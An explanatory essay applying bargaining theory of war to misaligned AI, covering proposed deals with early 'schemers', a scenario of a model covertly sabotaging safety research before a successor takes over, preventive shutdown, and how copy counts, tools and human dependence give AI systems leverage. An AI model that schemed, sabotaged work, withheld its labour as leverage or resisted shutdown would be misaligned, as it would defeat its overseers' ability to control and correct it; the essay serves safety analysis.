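# How deployment, copies and economic integration give AI systems bargaining power

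## Bargaining with AI systems and why growing power undermines agreements

An AI system's bargaining power is its ability to get good terms in a dispute with the people who build, run or regulate it. The idea matters mainly for misaligned AI, meaning a system that acts on goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Such a system and its developers may fight or settle, and the terms of a settlement depend on how each side would fare without one.

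A party's power here means its chance of winning a dispute and the harm it can do to the other side. An AI model's power depends partly on its skill at its tasks. It also depends on deployment, which means putting a trained model to work inside the company that made it or for customers, because deployment determines how many copies run, what they can access and how much people come to rely on them.

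Most of the theory comes from political science, where scholars have long asked why states go to war when war is so wasteful. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have borrowed it, and when they write about what an AI system "wants", they are usually describing its behavior. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, attributes preferences to AI systems based on what they reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states. Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes a similar view in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* For her purposes, a system need only act as though it can make a deal.

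### What a deal would look like

In 2025, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris set out a detailed proposal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and behaves strategically. In their opening scenario, set in March 2028, a company has handed its software engineering to a schemer. The model knows it is too weak to seize control, so it mostly does its job but occasionally and quietly sabotages safety research. Nine months later, with the first model's misalignment still undetected, the company deploys a successor that can do all of its AI research, and the successor takes over.

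A deal with the first model might have changed that. The company would offer to compensate the model by donating to a foundation, with the money earmarked for the model's interests. In return, the model would reveal its misalignment, for instance by showing that it can reason covertly. It would also stop its sabotage, report the security holes it knows about and contribute honest research ideas. The company would train the model on documents about the deal so that it keeps to the terms in other conversations and tasks. As the company confirmed that the model was cooperating, the model could spend part of the donation on anything harmless. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow for years, until people had better tools for judging whether the model had complied.

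The foundation is there because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot enforce a contract. Human trustees would represent the model's interests, and the model would mainly have to trust them rather than the company.

The proposal concerns early systems in particular. Redwood Research counts a misaligned AI as early if it has no more than about a 1% chance of emerging from the period of rapid AI progress with significant control of the future. Such a system has poor alternatives to a deal with humans. A takeover attempt would probably fail, and more capable models will soon make it obsolete. It could rely on a successor, but the successor would have to gain control and also care about the earlier system's goals. The two are unlikely to share goals if training can produce many different ones. The successor might repay a favor, but the early system cannot negotiate with a model that does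 not exist yet, whereas it can already negotiate with humans. It might also try to shape the successor's training, but it would then have to covertly solve the alignment problem that its own developers had failed to solve.

The three researchers guess that a misaligned system's prospects improve drastically once it can automate all of AI research and development. After that, a deal requires larger concessions, because a system that always values more resources and has a real chance of getting most of them might accept nothing less than a substantial share of the future's resources.

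There is little evidence so far on whether deals work. Transformer describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This suggests that a model will use a channel for complaint when it has one, and that payment may have added nothing. The experiment also did not test a capable system with a hidden plan.

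Deals could also backfire, because a standing offer of cash for evidence of past scheming might lead a system to scheme so that it has evidence to sell. Confessing is risky for the system, since developers who learn that a model is misaligned may retain it for retraining or keep it out of use, as the law professor Peter Salib points out in the same article. Researchers often deceive AI systems in tests, so a system has reason to suspect that any offer is another test. Redwood Research considers the credibility of human promises the main obstacle, and adds that the AI would similarly struggle to make a credible promise not to attempt a takeover later.

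### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

Promises of this kind are central to the bargaining model of war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) set out its standard form. Because fighting destroys things, two sides that foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on a similar division beforehand and share what the war would have destroyed. The puzzle is why they sometimes fight anyway.

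In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Many splits give both people more than $30, and any of these is better for both than a fight. Bargaining theorists call the $30 a disagreement point, meaning what a side gets if the two reach no agreement.

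More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let side A win with probability p, and let a conflict cause losses of c<sub>A</sub> to A and c<sub>B</sub> to B. A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>. If neither side likes to gamble, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies within the bargaining range, which runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>.

A side can improve its bargaining position by raising its own chance of winning a conflict or by increasing its opponent's losses from one. In the $100 example, if a fight cost the second person $40 instead of $20, fighting would be worth only $10 to that person, and the first could hold out for almost $90 even though their chance of winning hadn't changed.

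A disagreement point can also be worse than what a side had before the two met. Mohseni stresses this possibility for humans and AI. If a breakdown in relations would make people lose some of what they had before AI, even a peaceful agreement that both sides accept may leave them poorer than they were before AI.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties fight. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each gains by bluffing. A misaligned AI would have a strong motive to bluff, because even admitting that it is misaligned reveals private information. The other reason is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to conflict, but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it, and better information does not change this.

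### Why a rising party cannot promise to keep today's terms

Suppose one side is weak now but will be strong later. To avoid a fight while it is weak, it offers the other side generous, permanent terms. Once it is strong, it can demand better terms for itself, and the other side will give in because fighting by then would leave it even worse off. The declining side can foresee this, so without a court or other outside power to enforce the original terms, it may prefer to fight at once. Political scientists call this preventive war. With AI, the preventive action would be shutting down or restricting a system now because it will be stronger later.

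In Fearon's argument, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown more powerful. It can have this fear without expecting an attack, and without either side being especially greedy or mistaken about the other. People could therefore have reason to shut down an AI system even if they were sure it would never use force, as long as they expected its demands to grow with its power.

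A simple example shows how the size of the shift in power matters. Its numbers are invented for illustration, not taken from Fearon or Powell or estimated from real systems. Humans and a misaligned AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The AI's chance of winning a conflict now is 0.1. A conflict lowers humans' payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens, and whoever wins a conflict now keeps both prizes.

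If humans act now, they have a 0.9 chance of getting both prizes, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. They lose 0.1 to conflict, which leaves 1.7.

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first prize, which is 1. In the second period, the AI will concede only as much as humans would get from a conflict then. If the AI's chance of prevailing has risen to 0.15, a conflict would be worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 to humans. Peace is then worth up to 1.75 over the two periods, and the deal holds. If the AI's chance has risen to 0.4, the second period is worth only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to humans. Peace is then worth at most 1.5, and humans do better by acting now.

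| AI's chance of prevailing later | Value of peace to humans | Value of acting now | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 1.7 | The deal holds |
| 0.20 | 1 + 0.70 = 1.70 | 1.7 | Humans are indifferent |
| 0.40 | 1 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 1.7 | Humans act now |

In the last row, both sides do worse than they could. Humans would accept 1 now and 0.75 later, which would leave the AI 0.25. That is more than the 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 the AI can expect if humans act now, even before counting its own losses. Both would sign that deal if something could enforce it. But in the second period humans could get only 0.5 by fighting, so the AI would have no reason to give them the promised 0.75 rather than 0.5.

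The tipping point is a later chance of 0.2. The loss from conflict does not affect it, because it lowers what humans get by the same 0.1 on either path. If that loss grew between the periods, as it might if people came to depend on the AI, the balance would tip sooner.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI, once stronger, takes the whole gain from avoiding a conflict, as it does in Fearon's model. Suppose instead that humans make the final offer and that a conflict would cost the AI 0.1 too. With a 0.4 chance of prevailing, the AI would settle for anything above 0.3, so humans could keep about 0.7. Peace would then be worth 1.7 to humans, the same as acting now. Their stronger bargaining position raises the tipping point from a 0.2 chance of the AI prevailing to 0.4, above which humans again do better by acting now.

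Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left to divide after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. In symbols, the condition is

δM<sub>1</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>1</sub>(t) > B − [M<sub>1</sub>(t) + M<sub>2</sub>(t)]

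Here M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> are what the rising and the declining side can secure by fighting, B is the value of all present and future prizes, and δ is the weight the parties give to the next period relative to this one. In Powell's version of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prizes, and the rising side's chance of victory rises once, by Δ. If the parties are patient enough, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prizes, the chance of victory must rise by more than 0.25 for war to follow.

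Agreements can therefore survive larger shifts in power when war would do more damage, but the speed of a shift matters as well as its size. Spreading the same rise over more periods makes each step smaller. This helps only to the extent that the declining side values the good periods before the rise ends, and a very patient side will look ahead to its position afterward.

For early AI systems, the roles are partly reversed. A model that confesses gives up its main leverage, and its successors will soon make it obsolete, so it is the declining party and risks humans not keeping their side of the deal. Across generations of models, however, the AI side gains power. A deal with one early model can help people learn about the next generation, but it does not bind that generation.

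Fearon notes that a rising party may gain by giving up some of its new strength, since that can remove the reason to attack it. Redwood Research suggests making an AI's promises more credible by giving it a stake in a future that humans control, which it would lose by breaking its word. But a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a party that has since become far more powerful. Patell and Guest (2026) make this point in *Demonstrating Restraint* about the United States reassuring its rivals, and it applies to AI systems too.

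### Goldstein's application to AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory about states to AI systems in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025). He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have so little to lose from a conflict that the bargaining model would no longer apply.

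Goldstein defines power as the chance of victory, the p of the bargaining model, and treats the costs of war separately. He expects the AI side's chance to grow for three reasons. The first is scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as developers train with more data and computing power. Developers have a reason to keep going because better models are worth money. The second is emergent capabilities, abilities that are almost absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. The third is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, so that each gain speeds up the next.

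He worries most about sudden shifts in power, which leave the declining side less time to find allies, build up its own strength or reach an agreement. His historical cases include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a shift in power before it happened.

Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and then has to trust people not to exploit that. If people grant AI systems a right to improve themselves, the systems become stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right brings a limited power shift. However, Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that the two sides can keep bargaining and never fight when each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. In Powell's own version, even a sudden shift in power makes war certain only if it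 is fairly large relative to the cost of fighting. Permission to self-improve in small steps that people can check might therefore be negotiable, though an off-switch looks harder to divide into steps.

To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement. His suggestions for other causes of conflict include measuring AI capabilities better and increasing trade between humans and AI systems to make peace more valuable to both.

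The cap on capability growth follows from his account if capability drives the chance of victory. To support that link, he says only that scaling laws describe prediction error and that the resulting gains in capability could make AI systems more likely to prevail. Elsewhere in the paper, he warns that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict. This is also a problem for the cap, because developers could hold a model's test scores constant for a year while its position in the world changed a great deal. The bargaining model depends on that position, which affects the odds of victory and the costs of a fight. What besides capability changes an AI system's chance of prevailing, or the costs that a conflict with it would impose?

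## Capability and power are different things

An AI system's capability is what one copy of it can do on a task with given tools and a given amount of time. A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The definition includes tools and time because they change the result. For example, a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided may be able to do so with a calculator.

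Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, distinguish three senses of "capability" in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any conceivable set of affordances, meaning resources and opportunities. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain, such as a calculator it finds on the web. A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has no contextual or reachable capability to do so until someone loads it.

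In this scheme, a model's absolute capabilities may grow a great deal while it trains on a fixed body of text, but it can only output predictions for the current batch of data. Connecting the finished model to the internet, or to more people and computer systems, increases its contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine any proposal to change a system's access, even if the model stays the same.

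A single permission can make a large difference. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. But more access does not always mean more harmful influence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), extra resources may be irrelevant to the task, unreliable or well restricted, and some improve monitoring and recovery.

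People may also give AI systems more access for reasons that have little to do with how capable the systems are. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars between smaller states raise the perceived value of speed and autonomy in military systems, which could make decision-makers more willing to give AI systems sensitive information and control over actions. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs empirical work.

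An AI system's power in a dispute depends on who its opponent is and what that opponent stands to lose, which even a complete list of the system's capabilities leaves out.

### Winning, hurting and being needed

Goldstein measures power as the chance of victory, which depends on the opponent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) separates two ideas that people often merge when discussing advanced AI. A "supercapability" is an ability that is enormous by present standards. A "superpower" is an ability that far exceeds what everyone else has at the time, so at most one agent can hold a particular superpower. A system that could break into almost any computer in use today would have a supercapability, but it might still have a poor chance of winning against defenders with equally good AI.

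A party with little chance of winning can still have a strong bargaining position. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence," distinguishes brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants, from the power to hurt, which gets the opponent to hand it over. He notes that nobody believed the Soviet Union could take Chicago from the United States, but everyone accepted that it could destroy people and buildings there. Opposing strengths can cancel each other out, but hurting an enemy does little to reduce one's own pain. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," he writes, and it works best while a party holds it in reserve.

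Coercion works only if the victim has something to lose, understands which behavior will bring the harm, and believes that giving in will prevent it. The schemer in Redwood Research's scenario, which quietly sabotages safety research, harms its developer but extracts no concession, because nobody knows there is a demand to meet. The same conditions apply when people threaten an AI system. Schelling compares coercion to a driver who claims the right of way by risking a collision, which works if the other driver values his car or his limbs but fails against a vehicle with nobody in it. Likewise, a threat to shut down an AI system will change its behavior only if the system acts to preserve something it would lose.

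Withholding something people need can hurt them as much as destroying something they have. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory of power on this idea. He objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without specifying over whom, since the same person may dominate one neighbor and defer to another. In his theory, A depends on B more when A cares more about goals that B helps A reach, and less when A can reach those goals elsewhere. The costs of the alternatives count too, so an expensive substitute reduces dependence less than a cheap one. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

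P<sub>AB</sub> = D<sub>BA</sub> and P<sub>BA</sub> = D<sub>AB</sub>

A's power advantage is P<sub>AB</sub> − P<sub>BA</sub>. If this difference is zero, the relation is balanced, but each side may still have a great deal of power over the other.

Emerson illustrates the theory with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and take turns choosing games. A third child moves in nearby and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and so gains power over B without learning any new skill. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their games.

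He identifies four ways in which such a relation can return to balance. Applied to people who have come to depend on an AI system, they would look like this:

- People reduce their desire for what the AI supplies, for instance by deciding that they can live without a service.
- They cultivate other sources, such as a rival model or staff who can still do the work by hand.
- They increase the AI's stake in what people supply. Emerson's example is giving status to a valued group member. An AI counterpart might be the donation held in escrow that Redwood Research proposes.
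- They deny the AI alternative sources of what it needs, usually by forming a coalition. If every company that rents out computing power acted together, the AI could not turn from one to another.

Emerson contrasts these with "cost reduction," in which the weaker side changes its values so that the stronger side's demands hurt less. The imbalance remains, so people who had simply grown used to an AI system's terms would be as exposed to its next demand as before.

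### How each source of power enters a bargain

In the bargaining model, humans would concede at most p + h + w, where p is the AI's chance of winning a conflict and h + w is what the conflict would cost humans. The h term is the damage the AI could do, and w is the loss people would suffer if the AI's work stopped, after allowing for substitutes.

Some invented numbers show how much w can matter. Suppose p is 0.1 and h and w are both 0.05, in a dispute over a prize worth 1. Humans would concede up to 0.2. If people came to rely on the AI until w reached 0.3, while the model and its chance of winning stayed the same, humans would concede up to 0.45. With w still at 0.05, p would have to rise to 0.35 for humans to concede as much.

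A rise in p moves the whole range of possible deals toward the AI, including the least it would accept, while a rise in w raises only the most that humans would concede.

Dependence also differs from Schelling's power to hurt in that the AI need not threaten anything. A company that shuts down a system it relies on causes its own loss, so dependence makes preventive action more damaging to the company even when the AI does nothing.

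Four features of deployment feed into these quantities:

| Source of power | Effect on the AI's chance of prevailing | Effect on the human cost of conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of copies | Raises it, since more copies can do more at once | Raises it if the copies can do damage or people need their work |
| Tools and money | Raises it by letting the AI act, buy and hire | Raises it if the tools can damage something valuable |
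| Control of infrastructure | Raises it if the AI can operate the equipment | Raises it through outages and physical damage |
| Human dependence | Little direct effect, though it may delay a shutdown | Raises it by the value of the lost work, less substitutes |

Several rows fall under both columns because one event can do both kinds of harm. Schelling similarly observes that the bombing of London in 1940 caused Londoners pain and fear, and also created inefficiency for Churchill's government by making people late for work. A failure in a hospital's computer systems would harm patients and could also tie up the officials and engineers who would otherwise be containing the AI.

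Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave an early account of how capability and access combine. By power he means whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. He writes that a misaligned system's success in gaining power depends on its absolute capability and on the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. More computing power would let a system run more copies of itself. It might get money by stealing, investing or selling services, and an automated factory would be easier for it to control than one that needs workers.

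Each route has limits. The value of hacking skill depends on the defenses of the time, a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide. An AI system that outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform large organizations with the best technology, which may include AI systems that behave as intended. Carlsmith's account therefore offers no simple way to infer power from capability. It also focuses on how AI systems could gain and use resources. He lists increasing human reliance as something a power-seeking system might try to do, but reliance can also grow simply because a product is useful.

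### Three cases

A brilliant model that runs as a single copy with no network access may be able to design a new drug or plan a military campaign, but it can act only through its text output. Few people would notice if it stopped running. It would be unlikely to win a conflict, and the conflict would do little damage.

Even an undeployed model has a little power, because people read what it writes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. A sufficiently capable model might get itself deployed this way, which makes it harder to separate capability sharply from power.

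A mediocre model might run payroll for most employers and handle grid dispatch, the minute-by-minute decisions about which power plants supply how much electricity. It would probably lose any contest with a determined government. But if it stopped, wages would go unpaid and operators would have to balance the grid some other way. Nearly all of its effect on a dispute comes from w.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a system might matter even if it never seeks anything. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause that loss. This account fits the payroll model well. It shows that people are vulnerable, but not that the model can use their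 vulnerability to win concessions.

The last case compares the same model weights the day before and the day after a wide release. Every test under fixed conditions would give the same result on both days. But Sharkey and colleagues describe a sudden jump in distribution as a sudden jump in contextual and reachable capabilities, because far more people and systems now interact with the model.

The components of power grow at different speeds. If the developer has enough chips, the number of copies can rise quickly, and so can the number of accounts and tools those copies can use. Customers' dependence hardly changes in the first day, because they can still return to whatever they were using the day before. It grows later, as they hand over more work, retire their old systems and lose the staff who knew how to run them.

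Publishing a model's weights also lets defenders run copies, and by Drexler's reasoning an ability that everyone shares gives nobody a superpower. Wide release can therefore make a conflict more damaging while doing much less to improve the AI's chance of winning it. How these effects balance depends on whether defenders can trust their copies, since a misaligned model remains misaligned when used for defense.

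### Latent power

Power can exist without anyone using it. In *The Bases of Social Power*, French and Raven (1959) define one person's power over another as the greatest influence he could exert, and call influence "kinetic power." Emerson also treats power as a potential, which becomes visible only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather resist. An AI system that has never refused a task may therefore already have considerable power over the people who rely on it, and they could not tell how much from its record of compliance.

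Latent power is power that a party isn't using yet but could quickly start using. The clearest example is a trained model awaiting release. It has few users and limited access, but its developer could quickly expand both. An observer who looked only at current deployment would underestimate how fast the situation could change. Test scores alone might lead them to credit the model with power that depends on chips, permissions and customers it doesn't yet have.

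A developer can keep spare chips to run more copies of a model and set up accounts to give it access, but it cannot prepare dependence in advance, because customers forget how to manage without a product only after they have used it. Once a model has been part of customers' operations for years, much of their dependence may remain even if the developer switches it off for a month.

It also matters who can bring latent power into use. A system may be able to obtain additional copies or accounts itself if they are among its reachable capabilities. But only people can load a model in cold storage, so they control its latent power until they load it.

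### Whether the developer or the AI holds the leverage

Suppose a thousand hospitals rely on a model that a company runs. The hospitals depend directly on the company, which sets the price, can cut off a customer and can replace the model. So far, deployment has given bargaining power to the company and none to the AI. Mohseni similarly argues that the leverage people have over AI through chips and data centers belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint, and that other people benefit only if that group treats them well.

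The AI has leverage of its own only if it can withhold its work or redirect it toward other ends. It might refuse a class of tasks, do them badly, or use its access for something its developer did not authorize. To bargain, it must also make its conduct depend on what people do, as Schelling's account requires. A model that fails at random can do a lot of damage, but people can't improve its behavior by making concessions.

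The AI must also be hard to replace. Emerson treats linked relations as a network, so what happens between two parties depends on their ties to others. Here the customers depend on the developer, and the developer depends on the model. If an older model could do the work nearly as well, the current one would have little power over the developer, however badly the customers needed the service. Mohseni finds that when identical suppliers compete to provide an input, they bid one another down until each gets only what it would have without a deal. An AI that several rival models could replace would be in a similarly weak position, unless the rivals acted together.

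Customers' dependence on an AI strengthens its position if no good replacement exists. A developer that would lose its customers or face lawsuits after an outage has more to lose from shutting the model down than one whose product is a novelty. The customers' reliance gives the developer leverage over them, and it may also give the AI leverage over the developer. Measuring how much society depends on AI is therefore not enough to determine how much of the resulting power belongs to AI systems. That also depends on who can stop the work, who can restore it, and whether anyone else can do it.

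### Can a tool be party to a bargain?

Many people would object that a deployed AI is only a tool. Cities depend on water pumps but don't negotiate with them. On this view, all the leverage discussed above belongs to companies and governments, and it makes no sense to say that an AI has a bargaining position.

Mohseni concedes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the bargain is with the people who control it. But the bargaining analysis is based on behavior, so it requires only that the two sides can have different preferences, that each can affect how the other fares, and that the division of resources depends on what would happen if cooperation stopped. The two sides don't need to negotiate explicitly. Mohseni cites experiments in which AI systems acted as if they were pursuing goals their developers had not intended.

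Carlsmith sets a similar standard. A system counts as planning if people can predict its behavior by treating it as using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. Thermostats and forest fires do not qualify. The Go-playing program AlphaGo does, but its model of the world covers only the board. To include power in its plans, a system also needs what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which means it can work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if people tried to turn it off.

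This answers the claim that no AI could be a party to a bargain, but whether a particular system could be one is an empirical question. The payroll model in the example above probably couldn't. Carlsmith thinks that much of an automated economy might run on systems that lack planning or strategic awareness. To the extent that it does, the bargaining problem is between the people who own those systems and everyone else.

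A system can also have the wrong objectives without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should serve. This may be very harmful, but the AI does not try to acquire computing power or resist removal. But he expects systems that plan strategically toward unintended goals to usually seek power, because power is useful for so many goals.

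Carlsmith gives a rudimentary example from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to move blocks and lock them in place as barriers. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Carlsmith cautions that the setting was simple and that it is unclear how much planning was involved.

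He also argues that whether an agent seeks power depends on its circumstances as well as its goals. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the expected return on the effort is too low for most of them, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Similarly, an AI system might not seek power while getting it would take a long and risky effort, but might do so once deployment had made power easy to get, even if its goals and weights hadn't changed.

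## The number of running copies, and when many copies act as one party

Chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once, which makes the number of copies easier to estimate than most other sources of an AI system's power. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a group of chips can produce T output tokens per second in total and each copy writes s tokens per second, then

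number of copies = T / s

Chips that produce a million tokens per second can run 20,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 8 tokens per second. A copy writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish or a person to reply, so a developer can keep more than 20,000 copies open on the same chips.

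### What the world's chips could run

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a broad estimate of T. It covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which numbered about 3.4 million at the end of 2025 and made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on how much text the model has to read for each request. The last column below divides these totals by 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as roughly the minimum acceptable speed.

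| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Kind of use | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | General use | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 | Typical coding agent | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 | Agent with a long history | 500 million | about 14 million |

Memory explains much of the drop. To write a token, the chips have to move the model's weights from memory to the processors, which for Kimi K2.6 means 500 gigabytes. Many copies can share one such transfer, so it is efficient to run them together. But the chips must also fetch each copy's own stored record of the text it has read so far, and the longer these records are, the fewer copies fit on the chips. Agents, which are copies that work through a task in many steps with software tools, tend to build up long records, so the copies that matter most in a dispute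 are among the most expensive to run.

Epoch AI checked its theoretical model against 111 test runs on real hardware. From the fit, it estimated that chips reach about 65% of their nominal processing speed and 30% of their nominal memory speed, and it lowered its totals accordingly. The sizes of the leading closed models are unknown, but Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The same chips would run fewer copies of a larger model.

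No single company controls all these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five large US developers was using in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
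| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years, and in 2025 the company split it roughly evenly between research and serving its models.

Together, the two estimates give a rough copy count for OpenAI. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the chips in the serving estimate amount to about 8 million. The half of OpenAI's computing power that serves models is about 11% of those 8 million. At that share, it could run some 19 million copies of a Kimi-sized model as typical coding agents, or 1.6 million with long histories. These figures are probably too high for OpenAI's best models, which may be larger, and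 they assume its older chips serve models as efficiently as the newest ones. Another source of error is that H100 equivalents measure processing speed, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, while memory is often the limit for agents.

The amount of human labor the copies could replace is much harder to estimate. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that its models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch started from about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5. A person thinking for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, and at that rate it equaled only 2.4 to 24 million workers. A third method, which compares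 the computing power of chips with that of the human brain, gives about 100,000 for the same company at the same time.

Capacity is growing quickly by any of these measures. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4 times a year. By November, its *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power as a whole.

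### Why training a model also creates the means to run it

A developer that has just trained a large model already has the chips to run many copies of it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Generating one token takes about 2N, because each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. The operations used in training would therefore generate

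6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

A bigger model takes more computing power to run, but its developer also needed more to train it, so the model's size cancels out when estimating how many copies can run.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same cluster could then generate 60 trillion tokens in the next 90 days. That is about 7.7 million tokens per second, enough to run some 150,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. If the developer had used twice as many chips and finished training in 45 days, it could run about 300,000 copies.

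The number of copies a developer can run is a large part of a new model's latent power. Soon after training ends, the developer can use the training cluster to run as many copies as a large company has employees. If it uses the cluster to train the next model instead, the copies have to run elsewhere.

The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Idle processors.** Chips usually spend more of their time waiting for memory when they generate text than when they train. If training used 40% of their peak speed and generation used 10%, the cluster would run about 39,000 copies.
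- **Reading.** Input tokens take computing power too. If a copy reads 8,000 new tokens for every 1,000 it writes, the count falls to a ninth, or about 17,000. An agent that continues a long task avoids much of this cost by reusing its stored record.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Developers also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and the 6ND formula for training on text omits this. If it doubled the computing power that the developer used in the same 90 days, the cluster would be twice as large and could run twice as many copies. Since this kind of training consists largely of generating attempts, a developer is already running many copies before it releases the model.
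- **Other chips.** A developer owns or rents far more than it needs for one training run. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The result could be off by perhaps a factor of ten in either direction, but it is still accurate enough to show that a developer can run a model at scale without first needing a separate building program.

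### Two forecasts

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* made the number of copies central to an argument about AI risk. Karnofsky assumed only an AI that could do roughly what a person working remotely can do, arriving around 2036, whereas much of the earlier writing had imagined a single system far more intelligent than people. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that whoever trained such an AI could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each." That would be more than 1,000 times the number of Google employees, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and could also find ways to use chips more efficiently.

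His number is thousands of times higher than the one in the example above, where 150,000 copies running for 90 days equal about 38,000 copies running for a year. The 3D formula would give 300 million only if a developer trained on about 160 quadrillion tokens, some 8,000 times as many as in the example. Most of the difference comes from the assumption in Cotra's framework that training a human-level system takes enormously more compute than running it.

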